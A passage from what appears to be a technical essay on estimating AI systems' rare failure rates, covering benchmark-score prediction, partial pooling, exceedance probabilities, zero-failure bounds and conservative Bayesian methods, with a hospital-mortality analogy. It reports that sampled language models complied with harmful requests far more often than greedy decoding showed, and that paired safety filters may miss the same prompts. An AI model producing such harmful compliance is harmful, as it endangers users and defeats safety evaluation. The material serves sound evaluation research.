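The typical error for the least predictable system is about 40 times that for the most predictable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions for a benchmark were more accurate when it had many observed scores and correlated strongly with another benchmark. It also helped to have more scores for the system being predicted, another system that correlated closely with it, and recent systems in the table. Removing all other systems from the same developer, or all benchmarks in the same category, had no clear effect. Similarity in results therefore seems to be a better guide for pooling than labels such as developer or topic.

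They then trained a small model to predict the size of each error from these factors and from disagreement among several prediction methods. The median error was 1.8 points for the 20% of cells the model rated most reliable and 3.1 points for the top 60%. An evaluator could use such ratings to decide which benchmarks still need a real test. However, medians don't show how large the worst errors are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose them because a few large misses would dominate an average, but those misses may matter most to an evaluator looking for dangerous systems.

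### Systems that answered different questions

ProEval's score-based prior requires every reference system to have answered the same questions. In Every Eval Ever, a community archive of individual evaluation results, only 15% of system–benchmark pairs have data, and 59% of pairs of systems share no benchmark. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* introduces the Product Kernel Perspective Space (PKPS), which compares systems by their responses to similar questions.

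The method first converts all questions and responses to embeddings. The similarity of systems i and i′ is then a weighted average over every pair of their responses:

A(i, i′) = Σ_j Σ_l k_Q(q_j, q_l) k_R(r_ij, r_i′l) / Σ_j Σ_l k_Q(q_j, q_l).

Here j runs over the questions that system i answered and l over those that i′ answered. The kernel k_Q measures how similar two questions are, and k_R measures how similar the two responses are. Responses to unrelated questions therefore get little weight. Multidimensional scaling converts the similarities into positions in eight dimensions. The prediction for a system is a distance-weighted average over its five nearest neighbours. These positions resemble the latent coordinates in a multi-output Gaussian process, but they come from the text of the responses instead of the scores.

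The experiments used 93 systems on 18 tasks from HELM, an academic benchmark suite, and 45 systems on 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever. Predictions for a system excluded all other systems from the same developer. The table below shows mean absolute errors on a 100-point scale when each system had answered one or eight questions per task. The "paired version" compares only responses to identical questions. Item response theory estimates an ability for each system and a difficulty for each question.

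| Method | HELM, 1 question | HELM, 8 questions | Every Eval Ever, 1 question | Every Eval Ever, 8 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's own sample score | 29.2 | 9.2 | 22.4 | 8.1 |
| Item response theory | 34.8 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Paired version | 17.1 | 11.1 | 11.6 | 7.8 |
| PKPS | 13.7 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| PKPS and sample score combined | 12.6 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

With one question per task, PKPS had less than half the error of the system's own score. With eight questions, the system's own score was already more accurate than PKPS on HELM. More questions reduce the noise in a system's own score, but PKPS remains biased because it relies on neighbours. The combined estimate, α × own score + (1 − α) × PKPS prediction, was the most accurate in every column. It is a form of partial pooling that sets α by cross-validation instead of a formula based on τ² and s².

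For tasks on which a system had no results, the comparison was with BenchPress's matrix method. The next table again shows mean errors in points.

| Systems and share of cells observed | HELM, matrix method | HELM, PKPS | Every Eval Ever, matrix method | Every Eval Ever, PKPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 systems, 20% | 20.8 | 17.1 | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| 10 systems, 50% | 13.9 | 12.0 | 10.9 | 8.1 |
| All systems, 50% | 10.5 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 7.0 |

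PKPS helped most when there were few systems, because the matrix method had too little data to estimate its factors. With all 93 HELM systems, the two methods performed almost equally well. These errors are higher than BenchPress's 4.6 points partly because they are means instead of medians and because the experiments excluded each developer's other systems.

The experiments created gaps by deleting results at random. In practice, whether anyone has evaluated a system on a benchmark depends on the system's developer, its release date and how well people expect it to do. Errors on real gaps may therefore be larger than those reported.

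### What these errors mean for rare failures

An error of one percentage point is small when the failure rate is 40%, since an estimate of 41% would rarely change a decision. But if the failure rate is 0.1%, the same error is ten times the rate itself. The error is also larger on the logit scale, where going from 0.1% to 1.1% is a change of 2.4, compared with 0.04 for going from 40% to 41%.

ProEval's results already show the problem at failure rates of 2% to 3%. For Claude Opus 4.5 on GSM8K, random sampling had an error of 2.7 points with no variation between runs. This implies that no run sampled a failure, so every estimate was zero and the true failure rate was about 2.7%. The pooled estimate was off by 3.2 points, so it was either about 5.9%, more than twice the true rate, or slightly below zero. The higher figure is more likely because most of the other systems failed more often.

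In that comparison, an estimate of zero failures had a lower error than the pooled estimate. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, always estimating zero gives an error of 0.1 percentage points, which is lower than almost every error in these experiments. Absolute error therefore can't show which method is best for rare failures. A better test would compare how much probability each method assigned to the failure counts that evaluators later observed, because this heavily penalizes a method that assigns zero probability to a failure that can happen.

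BenchPress has a related problem with perfect scores. It moves them slightly below 100% before fitting, because the logit of 100% is infinite. On benchmarks where most systems never fail, the predictions depend more on the size of this arbitrary adjustment than on any evidence about how rare failures are.

The prior that ProEval learns from earlier scores would also miss most rare failures. If 15 reference systems each fail on 0.1% of a benchmark's questions, at most 1.5% of the questions have any recorded failure. The rest have a prior mean and variance of zero, like question 4 in the small example. A new system could fail on hundreds of them without changing the estimate, even if the evaluators tested those questions.

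## What shrinkage does to a rare failure rate

Partial pooling gives a system's own results a weight of w = τ²/(τ² + s²) and gives the rest to the group mean. For an ordinary benchmark score, the weight grows steadily with the number of trials. For a rare failure rate, the weight depends mainly on how many failures the evaluators have seen, which may be only one or two after hundreds of trials. The estimate for a bad system can then be close to the group mean.

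### The weight on a system's own failures

With k failures in n trials, the noise variance on the logit scale is, as before, about

s² ≈ 1/k + 1/(n − k).

When failures are rare, the second term is tiny. Dropping it and substituting 1/k for s² gives

w ≈ k/(k + 1/τ²).

In the invented data set, τ is 0.5, so 1/τ² is 4 and the prior counts for as much as four failures. If a system has two failures, its estimate puts about a third of the weight on its own data, whether those failures came in 40 trials or 2,000. A weight of one half takes four failures, which means about 80 trials at a failure rate of 5%, 400 at 1% and 4,000 at 0.1%.

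System H failed on 5% of its trials, a logit of −2.94, and the group mean is −4.60. With 2 failures in 40 trials, s² is 0.53 and w is 0.32, so the estimate is −4.60 + 0.32 × 1.65 = −4.06, a failure rate of 1.7%. With 10 failures in 200 trials, w is 0.70 and the estimate is 3.1%. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of trials at the same 5% observed rate. The last column gives the peak of the posterior on the logit scale, using the exact binomial likelihood instead of the normal approximation.

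| Trials | Failures | Weight on own data | Estimate, normal approximation | Estimate, binomial likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.19 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 40 | 2 | 0.32 | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.54 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| 200 | 10 | 0.70 | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.92 | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The fewer tests evaluators have run on a bad system, the more pooling understates its failure rate. A binomial likelihood gives lower estimates than a normal curve does because it falls off more slowly towards low failure rates, so pooling pulls the estimate down further.

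Pooling also makes unusually safe systems look worse. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 trials, an observed rate of 0.1%. The normal approximation estimates its failure rate at 0.6%, and the binomial likelihood estimates it at 0.4%. The approximation does worse because it treats one failure as weak evidence regardless of the number of trials, even though 999 passes are fairly strong evidence against a rate of 1%.

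The low estimates for H are correct if H comes from the assumed population. In that population, only about one system in 2,000 has a true failure rate above 5%, so two failures in 40 trials are much more likely to be bad luck. But if H does fail 5% of the time, an evaluator who relies on the pooled estimate will probably miss it. The next table shows how often a system would be flagged if the threshold were an estimate above 3%, using either the observed rate or the pooled estimate from the binomial likelihood.

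| Trials | Estimate used | Chance of flagging a system that fails 5% of the time | Chance of flagging a system that fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Observed rate | 60% | 6% |
| 40 | Pooled estimate | 1.4% | below 0.001% |
| 200 | Observed rate | 88% | 0.4% |
| 200 | Pooled estimate | 42% | below 0.001% |

In 40 trials, it takes six failures to raise a system's pooled estimate above 3%, but only two to raise its observed rate above 3%. Pooling therefore removes almost all of the false alarms, along with almost all of the true ones.

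### Posterior means vary too little

Pooled estimates are also less spread out than the true rates. If every system has the same s², the observed logits have variance τ² + s². Each estimate moves w times as far from the mean as the observed logit, so the estimates have variance

w²(τ² + s²) = wτ².

The missing variance, (1 − w)τ², equals each system's posterior variance. Point estimates leave out this uncertainty, so they make the systems look more alike than they are.

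The result holds in any two-level hierarchical model, normal or not. The variance among the posterior means is at most the posterior expectation of the variance among the true values, and the two are equal only if the data leave no uncertainty about how the systems differ. Thomas Louis proved the inequality for normal distributions in 1984, and Malay Ghosh extended it to other distributions in 1992. Ginestet (2011), in *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology*, calls it the Ghosh–Louis theorem.

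The effect is largest in the tails, where evaluators look for dangerous systems. Suppose 1,000 systems come from the population in the invented data set, and each has about two failures' worth of data, so that w = 0.33. About 50 of them have true failure rates above 2.2%. The standard deviation of the posterior means is √0.33 ≈ 0.57 times that of the true logits, so the 2.2% threshold is 1.645/0.57 ≈ 2.9 standard deviations above their mean instead of 1.645. Only about two of the systems have posterior means above it.

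| | Number above 2.2% | How many of these have true rates above 2.2% |
|---|---|---|
| True rates | 50 | 50 |
| Observed rates | 172 | 31 |
| Posterior means | 2 | 1 |

The observed rates instead produce many false alarms. Two-thirds of their variance on the logit scale is noise, and more than 80% of the systems with observed rates above the threshold have true rates below it. Most of the systems with the worst raw results were unlucky, and many would look ordinary if tested again. Shrinkage also cuts the expected squared error on the logit scale to a third of its raw value. An evaluator who rejects pooling because it hides bad systems needs another way to handle these false alarms.

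When all systems have equally informative data, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so the 50 systems with the highest observed rates also have the highest posterior means. The evaluator can therefore keep the pooled model and follow up more systems by lowering the threshold or using a different summary of the posterior.

### Exceedance probabilities

An evaluator deciding whether a system is too dangerous needs its exceedance probability, the posterior probability that its failure rate is above a stated threshold. Unlike a point estimate, this accounts for the remaining uncertainty about that rate. The table gives the exceedance probability for a threshold of 3%, computed by numerical integration with the binomial likelihood. The group mean stays at 1%, and τ is either 0.5, as before, or 1.

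| System | Probability of a rate above 3%, τ = 0.5 | Probability of a rate above 3%, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A to G, each 2 failures in 200 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| H, 2 failures in 40 | 5% | 37% |
| H, 10 failures in 200 | 42% | 83% |
| A new system with no trials | 1.3% | 13% |

With τ = 0.5 and 2 failures in 40, H's point estimate is 1.4%, close to the 1.0% for systems A to G, but its exceedance probability is more than 30 times theirs. An evaluator who saw only the point estimates could easily miss this difference.

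The probability at which to raise an alarm depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose that missing a bad system is c times as bad as a false alarm, and let P be the exceedance probability. Raising the alarm has an expected loss of 1 − P and staying silent has an expected loss of cP, so the evaluator should raise the alarm when P is above 1/(1 + c). If a miss is 50 times as bad, the cut-off is about 2%. With τ = 0.5, this rule flags H in both versions and none of systems A to G.

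If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, so a system is flagged when its posterior median is above the threshold. Ginestet proves this and shows that a different posterior quantile is needed when one error is worse than the other. In his simulations with equally weighted errors, posterior means classified nearly as well as medians. Under-dispersion therefore does little harm when misses and false alarms matter equally. In the example with 1,000 systems, flagging only two would then be close to optimal. It is a poor policy for dangerous failures because a miss is usually far worse than another round of testing.

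Exceedance probabilities still depend on the model. When H has 2 failures in 40, doubling τ raises its exceedance probability from 5% to 37%, a much larger change than in most point estimates. If the assumed population is too narrow, H's probability will be too low, and readers can't detect the error from the number alone. Varying τ, or averaging over it, therefore matters even more here than for point estimates.

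### Estimates with a realistic spread

Sometimes evaluators want to know how many systems in a group exceed a threshold, such as how many of 84 fail more than 2% of the time. The expected number is the sum of each system's probability of exceeding the threshold. But evaluators often publish one number per system, and readers will count how many are above the threshold. If those numbers are posterior means, the count will be too low when the threshold is in the upper tail.

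Constrained Bayes estimates, which Louis and Ghosh developed, correct the spread. They stretch the posterior means m_j away from their average m̄ until their variance matches the expected variance of the true values. With J systems and independent posteriors with variances V_j, the estimates are

m̄ + a(m_j − m̄), with a² = 1 + (1 − 1/J) Σ V_j / Σ (m_j − m̄)².

In a large group with equally informative data, a is about 1/√w, so each system's own result gets a weight of √w instead of w. For w = 1/3, the weight rises from 0.33 to 0.58. The expected squared error per system rises from 0.67τ² to 0.85τ², still less than half the 2τ² of the raw logits.

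Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, go further and match the whole distribution. They set three goals, namely a good histogram of the true values, good ranks, and good estimates for individual systems. Posterior means are optimal for squared error but can do badly on the histogram and the ranks. The triple-goal method has three steps:

1. Average the systems' posterior distributions, which gives the best estimate of the distribution of true values across the group.
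2. Divide this distribution into J equally probable parts and take the median of each part.
3. Rank the systems by their average rank in the posterior, and give the lowest value to the lowest-ranked system, the next value to the next system, and so on.

*Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models* (Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues, 2006) acknowledges that no single set of estimates can be optimal for all three goals, but argues that using one set that performs well on all of them makes results easier to communicate and more credible. The calculations need only draws from the posterior. Lockwood's R function `triple_goal` returns the posterior means, constrained Bayes estimates and triple-goal estimates together.

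The following estimates for H use the normal approximation and treat systems A to H as the whole group.

| Summary | H, 2 failures in 40 | H, 10 failures in 200 | What the summary is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 5.0% | 5.0% | Recording what happened in the test |
| Posterior mean of the logit | 1.7% | 3.1% | Smallest expected squared error on the logit scale |
| Constrained Bayes | 3.2% | 4.6% | Correct variance across the group |
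| Triple-goal | 2.1% | 3.2% | Good distribution and ranks across the group |

Constrained Bayes almost doubles H's estimate in the first version, from 1.7% to 3.2%, without any new trials. It stretches the estimates apart, and because systems A to G have identical results, most of the added spread goes to H. The triple-goal method has to give systems A to G seven different estimates, from about 0.5% to 1.6%, even though each failed twice in 200 trials. Both methods are useful for describing a large group, but the exceedance probability is better for deciding what to do about H.

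### Mean, median or upper percentile

The estimate of a rare failure rate can vary widely depending on which summary of the posterior the evaluator reports. Suppose the posterior for a system's logit is normal, centred on the logit of 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.5, which is realistic for a system with few failures and a wide prior. Converting logits to failure rates compresses the lower half of the distribution into the range between 0 and 0.1% and stretches the upper half over much higher rates.

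| Summary of the same posterior | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Peak of the density, on the failure-rate scale | 0.01% |
| Median | 0.1% |
| Mean | 0.3% |
| 95th percentile | 1.2% |

Converting a logit to a rate preserves the median, because half the probability stays on each side of it, but it doesn't preserve the mean. Converting the posterior mean of the logit therefore gives the median failure rate, so the 1.7% and 3.1% for system H are medians. For small rates, the mean failure rate is roughly the median times exp(v/2), where v is the variance of the logit. Here that factor is exp(1.125) ≈ 3.1.

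Which summary to report depends on the decision. If a developer plans a million uses and cares about the total number of failures, the mean is the right summary. It gives about 3,000 failures, while the median would give 1,000. If the developer may release the system only when its failure rate is very probably below 1%, the 95th percentile is more relevant, and this system doesn't pass. An evaluator who reports "0.1%" without saying it is the median could mislead the developer in either case.

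The gap between the posterior mean and median shrinks quickly as data accumulate. For H, with 2 failures in 40 and τ = 0.5, the exact posterior has a median of 1.4% and a mean of 1.6%. But much of this agreement comes from the narrow prior, and the two would be further apart with a larger τ.

The triple-goal estimates don't depend on the choice of scale. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012) points out that analysing ratios directly gives the same triple-goal estimates as analysing their logarithms and converting back. The same is true of failure rates and their logits.

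### Hospital Compare

Hospitals provide a large-scale test of how shrinkage affects the units with least data, with hospitals in place of AI systems and deaths in place of failures. In 2007, Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, introduced a model to publish each hospital's death rate within 30 days of a heart attack. The model is a logistic regression with risk factors for each patient and an effect for each hospital. It partially pools the hospitals by drawing their effects from one normal distribution, with the same mean and variance for small and large hospitals.

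Small hospitals therefore get estimates close to the national average. In *When Public Reporting Misleads the Public*, Silber (2019) calculated how much weight the published figures gave to each hospital's own death rate. The weight was about 0.05 for the smallest fifth of hospitals, and generally below 0.5 even for very large ones.

This would be reasonable if small hospitals were average, but many studies have found higher death rates where doctors treat fewer cases. *Hospital Volume and 30-Day Mortality for Three Common Medical Conditions* (Ross, Normand and colleagues, 2010) found that higher volume went with lower mortality for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. *The Hospital Compare mortality model and the volume-outcome relationship* (Jeffrey Silber and colleagues, 2010) examined 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals and found that Medicare's model significantly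 underestimated deaths at the small hospitals. As a group, patients at the smallest fifth of hospitals had a 50% higher risk of death than those at the largest fifth.

A single small hospital has too few patients to show whether its estimate is wrong, but thousands of small hospitals together have enough. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, used this to test the model on new data. They fitted it to two years of heart-attack admissions and predicted the next six months. The smallest fifth of hospitals, each with at most 23 cases in three years, had 1,302 patients in those six months. Because patients at small hospitals were older and sicker, George and colleagues matched each of these patients with five similar patients at the largest fifth of hospitals.

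| 30-day death rate | Small hospitals | Matched patients at large hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted with one target for all hospitals | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted with a target that depends on volume | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Medicare's form of the model predicted a gap of 1.5 percentage points, when the real one was 8.5. It predicted about 68 fewer than the 369 deaths that occurred at the small hospitals, a shortfall of more than four standard errors. Changing only the target towards which the estimates shrank, by letting the group mean depend on the number of patients, nearly removed the error for small hospitals.

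The problem was not visible in the original model's intervals either. For smaller hospitals, the width of the posterior hardly depended on the number of patients, because it came almost entirely from the shared prior. George and colleagues classified a hospital as high-mortality only if its whole 95% interval lay above the national average. By that rule, all 1,116 hospitals in the lowest quarter by patient volume were average under the original model, but 906 of them were high-mortality under the fullest model, which also included nurse staffing and other hospital attributes. Across all 4,396 hospitals, the number classified as high-mortality rose from 30 under the original model to 1,028 under the fullest.

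The matched comparison strongly supports a higher average death rate at small hospitals, but it doesn't confirm each of the 906 classifications, because most of the evidence against any one hospital comes from other small hospitals. Unmeasured differences between patients could also explain part of the gap in deaths. Even then, the original model would still have failed to predict the deaths that occurred.

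### The statisticians' reply

Medicare's administrators had already asked for advice on such criticisms, and a committee of six statisticians reported in January 2012. Its chair was Thomas Louis, who also worked on constrained and triple-goal estimates. The report, by Ash and colleagues, defended shrinkage with the example of a hospital that admits two heart-attack patients. The hospital's observed death rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, but the national rate is about 16%, and any hospital's true rate is very unlikely to lie outside 5% to 25%. Publishing the observed rate would therefore be a mistake, even though it is the only direct evidence about that hospital. The report added that if the true differences between hospitals are small, a large reduction in the reported differences is appropriate.

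The committee partly agreed with the critics about the choice of target. It called Medicare's approach effective, but made it a top priority to evaluate targets that depend on hospital attributes. It also recommended publishing exceedance probabilities and considering estimates with a realistic spread. Its main reservation was about using patient volume as the attribute, because low volume may be a result of poor performance as well as a cause. Using volume from earlier years would avoid much of this problem. Similarly, the number of trials on an AI system is a risky predictor of its failure rate if evaluators stop testing early when a system looks safe.

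The committee also distinguished two questions that a published rate might answer. Medicare had asked how each hospital compares with the national standard for patients like its own. A patient wants to know which hospital to choose, and Ash and colleagues thought a model for that purpose should include all relevant hospital characteristics. Much of Silber's criticism concerns the patient's question, since the website invites patients to use the figures to choose a hospital.

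Group-specific targets disadvantage good hospitals in bad groups. An excellent small hospital's estimate would shrink towards its peers' poor average, and the hospital has too few patients to show that it is different. Attributes that explain some of the variation also make τ smaller, so each hospital's own results get less weight. Silber replies that the estimates are still less biased on average, and that ignoring attributes makes every small hospital look average, however good or bad it is. George and colleagues suggest publishing the uncertainty and looking for further attributes that separate the better small hospitals from the rest.

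The same trade-off would apply to system H. Suppose H had no safety training, and evaluators know that such systems typically fail 3% of the time. If τ is still 0.5, H's estimate after 2 failures in 40 trials rises from 1.7% to 3.5%. But another system without safety training that fails twice in 200 trials would get an estimate of 2.1%, about twice its observed rate of 1%.

In *Quality of Quality Measurement*, Glance, Li and Dick (2016) simulated hospitals of known quality to measure the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Hierarchical models and models without shrinkage were both highly accurate for very bad hospitals with very many cases. For hospitals with few cases, the two kinds of model made different errors, according to figures in *OR Manager* (2016), a trade magazine for surgical managers.

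| At low case volumes | Hierarchical model | Model without shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality hospitals missed | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| Share of flagged hospitals that were really average | 5.3% | 38.9% |

For every 1,000 low-quality hospitals, the hierarchical model would correctly flag 94 and raise about 5 false alarms, while the other model would correctly flag 347 and raise about 220. Glance and colleagues conclude that the hierarchical model may be the better choice if wrongly penalizing an average hospital is worse than missing a bad one, which is plausible when the ratings determine payments. For an AI evaluator, a false alarm may only mean running more tests, while a miss may mean releasing a dangerous system. It could then be reasonable to accept 220 false alarms to find 253 more bad systems. To catch more bad systems while still pooling, the evaluator can lower the exceedance probability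 that triggers further tests.

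## What can be concluded when no failures are seen

When failures are rare, many systems pass every trial, and an observed failure rate of zero is weak evidence about the true rate. A system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)²⁰⁰ chance of passing 200 trials in a row. This chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%. That is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 200 clean trials, because a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. After n clean trials, the bound is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean trials, and a bound of 0.001% requires about 300,000.

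The rule assumes independent trials from the stated distribution of tests. It assumes nothing about other systems.

### What a population prior adds

Suppose the evaluators have also tested many similar systems, whose failure rates follow a Beta(1, 999) distribution with a mean of 0.1%, and they use this distribution as the prior. A Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + k, b + n − k) posterior after k failures in n trials, so seeing no failures in 200 trials gives Beta(1, 1199). The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/1199), or about 0.25%.

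| Evidence | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 200 clean trials alone | 1.5% |
| Population prior alone | 0.30% |
| Both | 0.25% |

The population prior gives a bound of 0.30% before any testing, and the 200 trials lower it only slightly, to 0.25%. Without the prior, reaching 0.25% would take about 1,200 clean trials. The prior replaces the other 1,000 trials, so the gain comes entirely from assuming that this system belongs to the population.

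Under the prior, only about one system in 23,000 fails more than 1% of the time. Suppose the system being tested had different safety training and does fail 1% of the time. It has a 13% chance of passing all 200 trials, and if it does, the evaluator will report with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.25%. Passing every trial is weak evidence that the system belongs to the population the prior describes, because members of that population pass every trial 83% of the time on average, only about six times as often as a system with a 1% failure rate.

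### Priors with a mass at zero

A Beta distribution gives no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. An evaluator who thinks failure may be impossible can assign some probability to that value, called a point mass. Suppose there is a 50% chance that failure is impossible, and that otherwise the rate comes from Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1%. The probability of seeing no failures in 200 trials is 1 if failure is impossible and 99/(99 + 200), or 0.33, otherwise. By Bayes' rule, seeing no failures in those trials raises the probability that failure is impossible from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.33), or 75%.

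That figure depends heavily on what the evaluator assumes about the other case.

| Distribution of the rate if failure is possible | Mean rate | Probability that failure is impossible, after 200 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 55% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 75% |
| Uniform | 50% | 99.5% |

If the alternative to a system that can't fail is one with a higher failure rate, a record with no failures is less likely under that alternative, so the record is stronger evidence that failure is impossible. An evaluator who chose the uniform distribution over failure rates out of caution would therefore end up almost certain that the system can't fail.

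The prior probability that failure is impossible matters most for claims about long-run use. After 200 trials without a failure, the Beta(1, 99) prior alone gives a chance of 299/1,000,299, or 0.03%, that a further million trials will have none. If the prior also includes even odds that failure is impossible, the chance is 75%. The data are the same in both cases, and 200 trials can't distinguish a failure rate of zero from a rate of one in 100,000. A single failure would reduce the probability that failure is impossible to zero.

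Such a mass is defensible when the evaluator can identify a mechanism that rules out the failure across the whole test distribution. For example, a system with no network access can't send an email, and a formal proof can exclude some errors in a program. Even then, the mass should be no larger than the probability that the mechanism works as described.

The assumption that a failure is impossible is hard to defend for behaviour that a language model has only learned to avoid. Standard sampling gives every token some probability, so any harmful text can appear unless the sampling rule removes unlikely tokens. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely response, but with 74% at least once when 10,000 responses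 to each were sampled. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automated judge decided which responses were harmful, and it probably raised some false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags one response in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of the requests. However, if the judge is about equally reliable on both models, Olmo's figure limits false alarms to roughly 18% of the requests, far below Llama's 74%.

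### Letting the worst prior decide

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a probability for each of a few ranges of failure rates, instead of choosing a single prior. The method then finds the prior that gives the worst answer among all those that fit these beliefs. Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and other reliability researchers developed the method for safety-critical software, such as the software in nuclear plant protection systems.

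In a special case that Strigini and Povyakalo studied in 2013, the assessor states only a probability p₀ that failure is impossible. The remaining probability can lie anywhere above zero, and the worst prior puts it all on a single rate x. After k clean trials, the probability of passing m more is

[p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − x)^(k+m)] / [p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − x)^k],

and the method chooses x to make this as small as possible. A very high rate would do little damage, because k clean trials would almost rule it out. A very low rate would rarely cause a failure in the next m trials. The worst rate lies in between, low enough to survive the test and high enough to cause trouble later.

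The table applies this to 200 clean trials and even odds on impossibility.

| Further trials | Chance of passing them all, Beta(1, 99) alternative | Chance in the worst case | Worst rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 83% | 0.44% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 60% | 0.15% |
| Unlimited | 75% | 50% | Approaches 0 |

In the last row, the worst-case chance after 200 clean trials is no higher than the 50% the assessor started with. The rise to 75% came from assuming that a system capable of failing does so about 1% of the time.

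Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the general problem for any number of ranges and observed failures. They compare their answers with those from a uniform prior, under which 4,602 clean trials give a 99% chance of passing the next 46. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates. Under the worst prior consistent with those probabilities, the same claim needs between 39,294 and 46,861 clean trials, depending on where the ranges begin and end. In the case that needs 46,861, nearly all of the worst prior's weight lies on a failure rate of about 0.024%. The claim based on 4,602 trials therefore relied mostly on the smooth shape of the uniform prior, for which the assessor may have had no evidence.

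The method can also give answers that look absurd. If the assessor has stated only a probability that failure is impossible, one failure in a million trials makes the worst-case chance of future success zero. This happens because the failure rules out a failure rate of zero, and the assessor has said nothing to rule out a rate close to 100%. Salako and Muhammad defend this result as an accurate account of what such limited beliefs can justify. I agree, but in practice an assessor must also say how likely a high failure rate is. They also stress that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be for another. The calculations still assume independent trials, although Salako and Zhao had already found that small departures from independence can change the conclusions considerably.

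### A hierarchical model with ranges of priors

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, combine partial pooling with a set of priors. Their model, HIP-LLM, groups benchmarks into domains such as coding and reasoning. Within a domain, each benchmark's success probability θ comes from a common distribution:

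θ ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν), with μ ~ Beta(a, b) and ν ~ Gamma(c, d).

Here μ is the typical success probability in the domain, and a larger ν means that the benchmarks are more alike and are pooled more strongly. The analyst gives a range for each of a, b, c and d instead of a fixed value. Each combination of values produces its own posterior, and HIP-LLM reports the envelope, which is the lowest and highest posterior probabilities across them all. It also weights the benchmarks by how often users will bring each kind of task (the operational profile).

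If the evaluator accepts any prior from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(1, 999), the upper bound on the failure rate after 200 trials without a failure ranges from 0.25% to 1.0%, depending on the prior. Reporting such an envelope shows the reader that the choice of population changes the bound by a factor of four.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested two OpenAI and two Anthropic models on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. The operational profile mattered most for GPT-4o, which scored 91% on one reasoning benchmark and 55% on the other. Raising the weight of the harder benchmark from 10% to 90% lowers GPT-4o's weighted average from 87% to 59%. The same change lowers Claude Sonnet 4.5's average from 89% to 85%.

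They also simulated a system with a known success rate of 58.6% and 100 to 1,000 trials per benchmark. With weights based on the sizes of the data sets, *HiBayES* gave a median estimate of 57.3% and a 90% interval from 55.5% to 59.2%. The medians from HIP-LLM ranged from 57.1% to 57.5% as the prior varied, a much smaller change than sampling error could cause. This suggests that the choice of prior matters little when failures are common and there are hundreds of trials, but the experiment doesn't cover tests with no failures, where the prior has far more influence.

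Rare failures would require different ranges for a and b. In the main experiments, both run from 1 to 12, which puts the prior mean of μ between 8% and 92%, so even the most optimistic prior has an expected failure rate of about 8%. HIP-LLM also searches less thoroughly than conservative Bayesian inference. It covers only Beta and Gamma shapes and tries 160 combinations per domain, so the true envelope may be wider than the reported one. It also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, which excludes agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

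### Evidence from a system's parts

Knowledge of how a system works can provide evidence that a careful choice of prior can't, without more trials. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this in its account of how BMW assessed its first car that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. Three sensors look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. With uniform priors, their expected failure rates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, at least two miss the same pedestrian about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same estimate, or about 100 times as many.

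The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If the third sensor missed 10% of the pedestrians that the second one missed, perhaps because of heavy rain, the combined failure rate would be almost 20 times higher. The 1,000 encounters could easily fail to show this, since the second sensor missed only one pedestrian. The same caution applies to an AI system with two safety filters, which may both overlook the same unusual prompts.

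### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

A sampled language model can refuse a request 99 times and comply on the hundredth. Each prompt therefore has its own probability of failure, and that probability can vary by many orders of magnitude across prompts that all look safe when each is tried once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures these probabilities on a small set of prompts and extrapolates to a much larger set.

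Let Q(n) be the per-prompt probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples, suggests that for many distributions

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−r)

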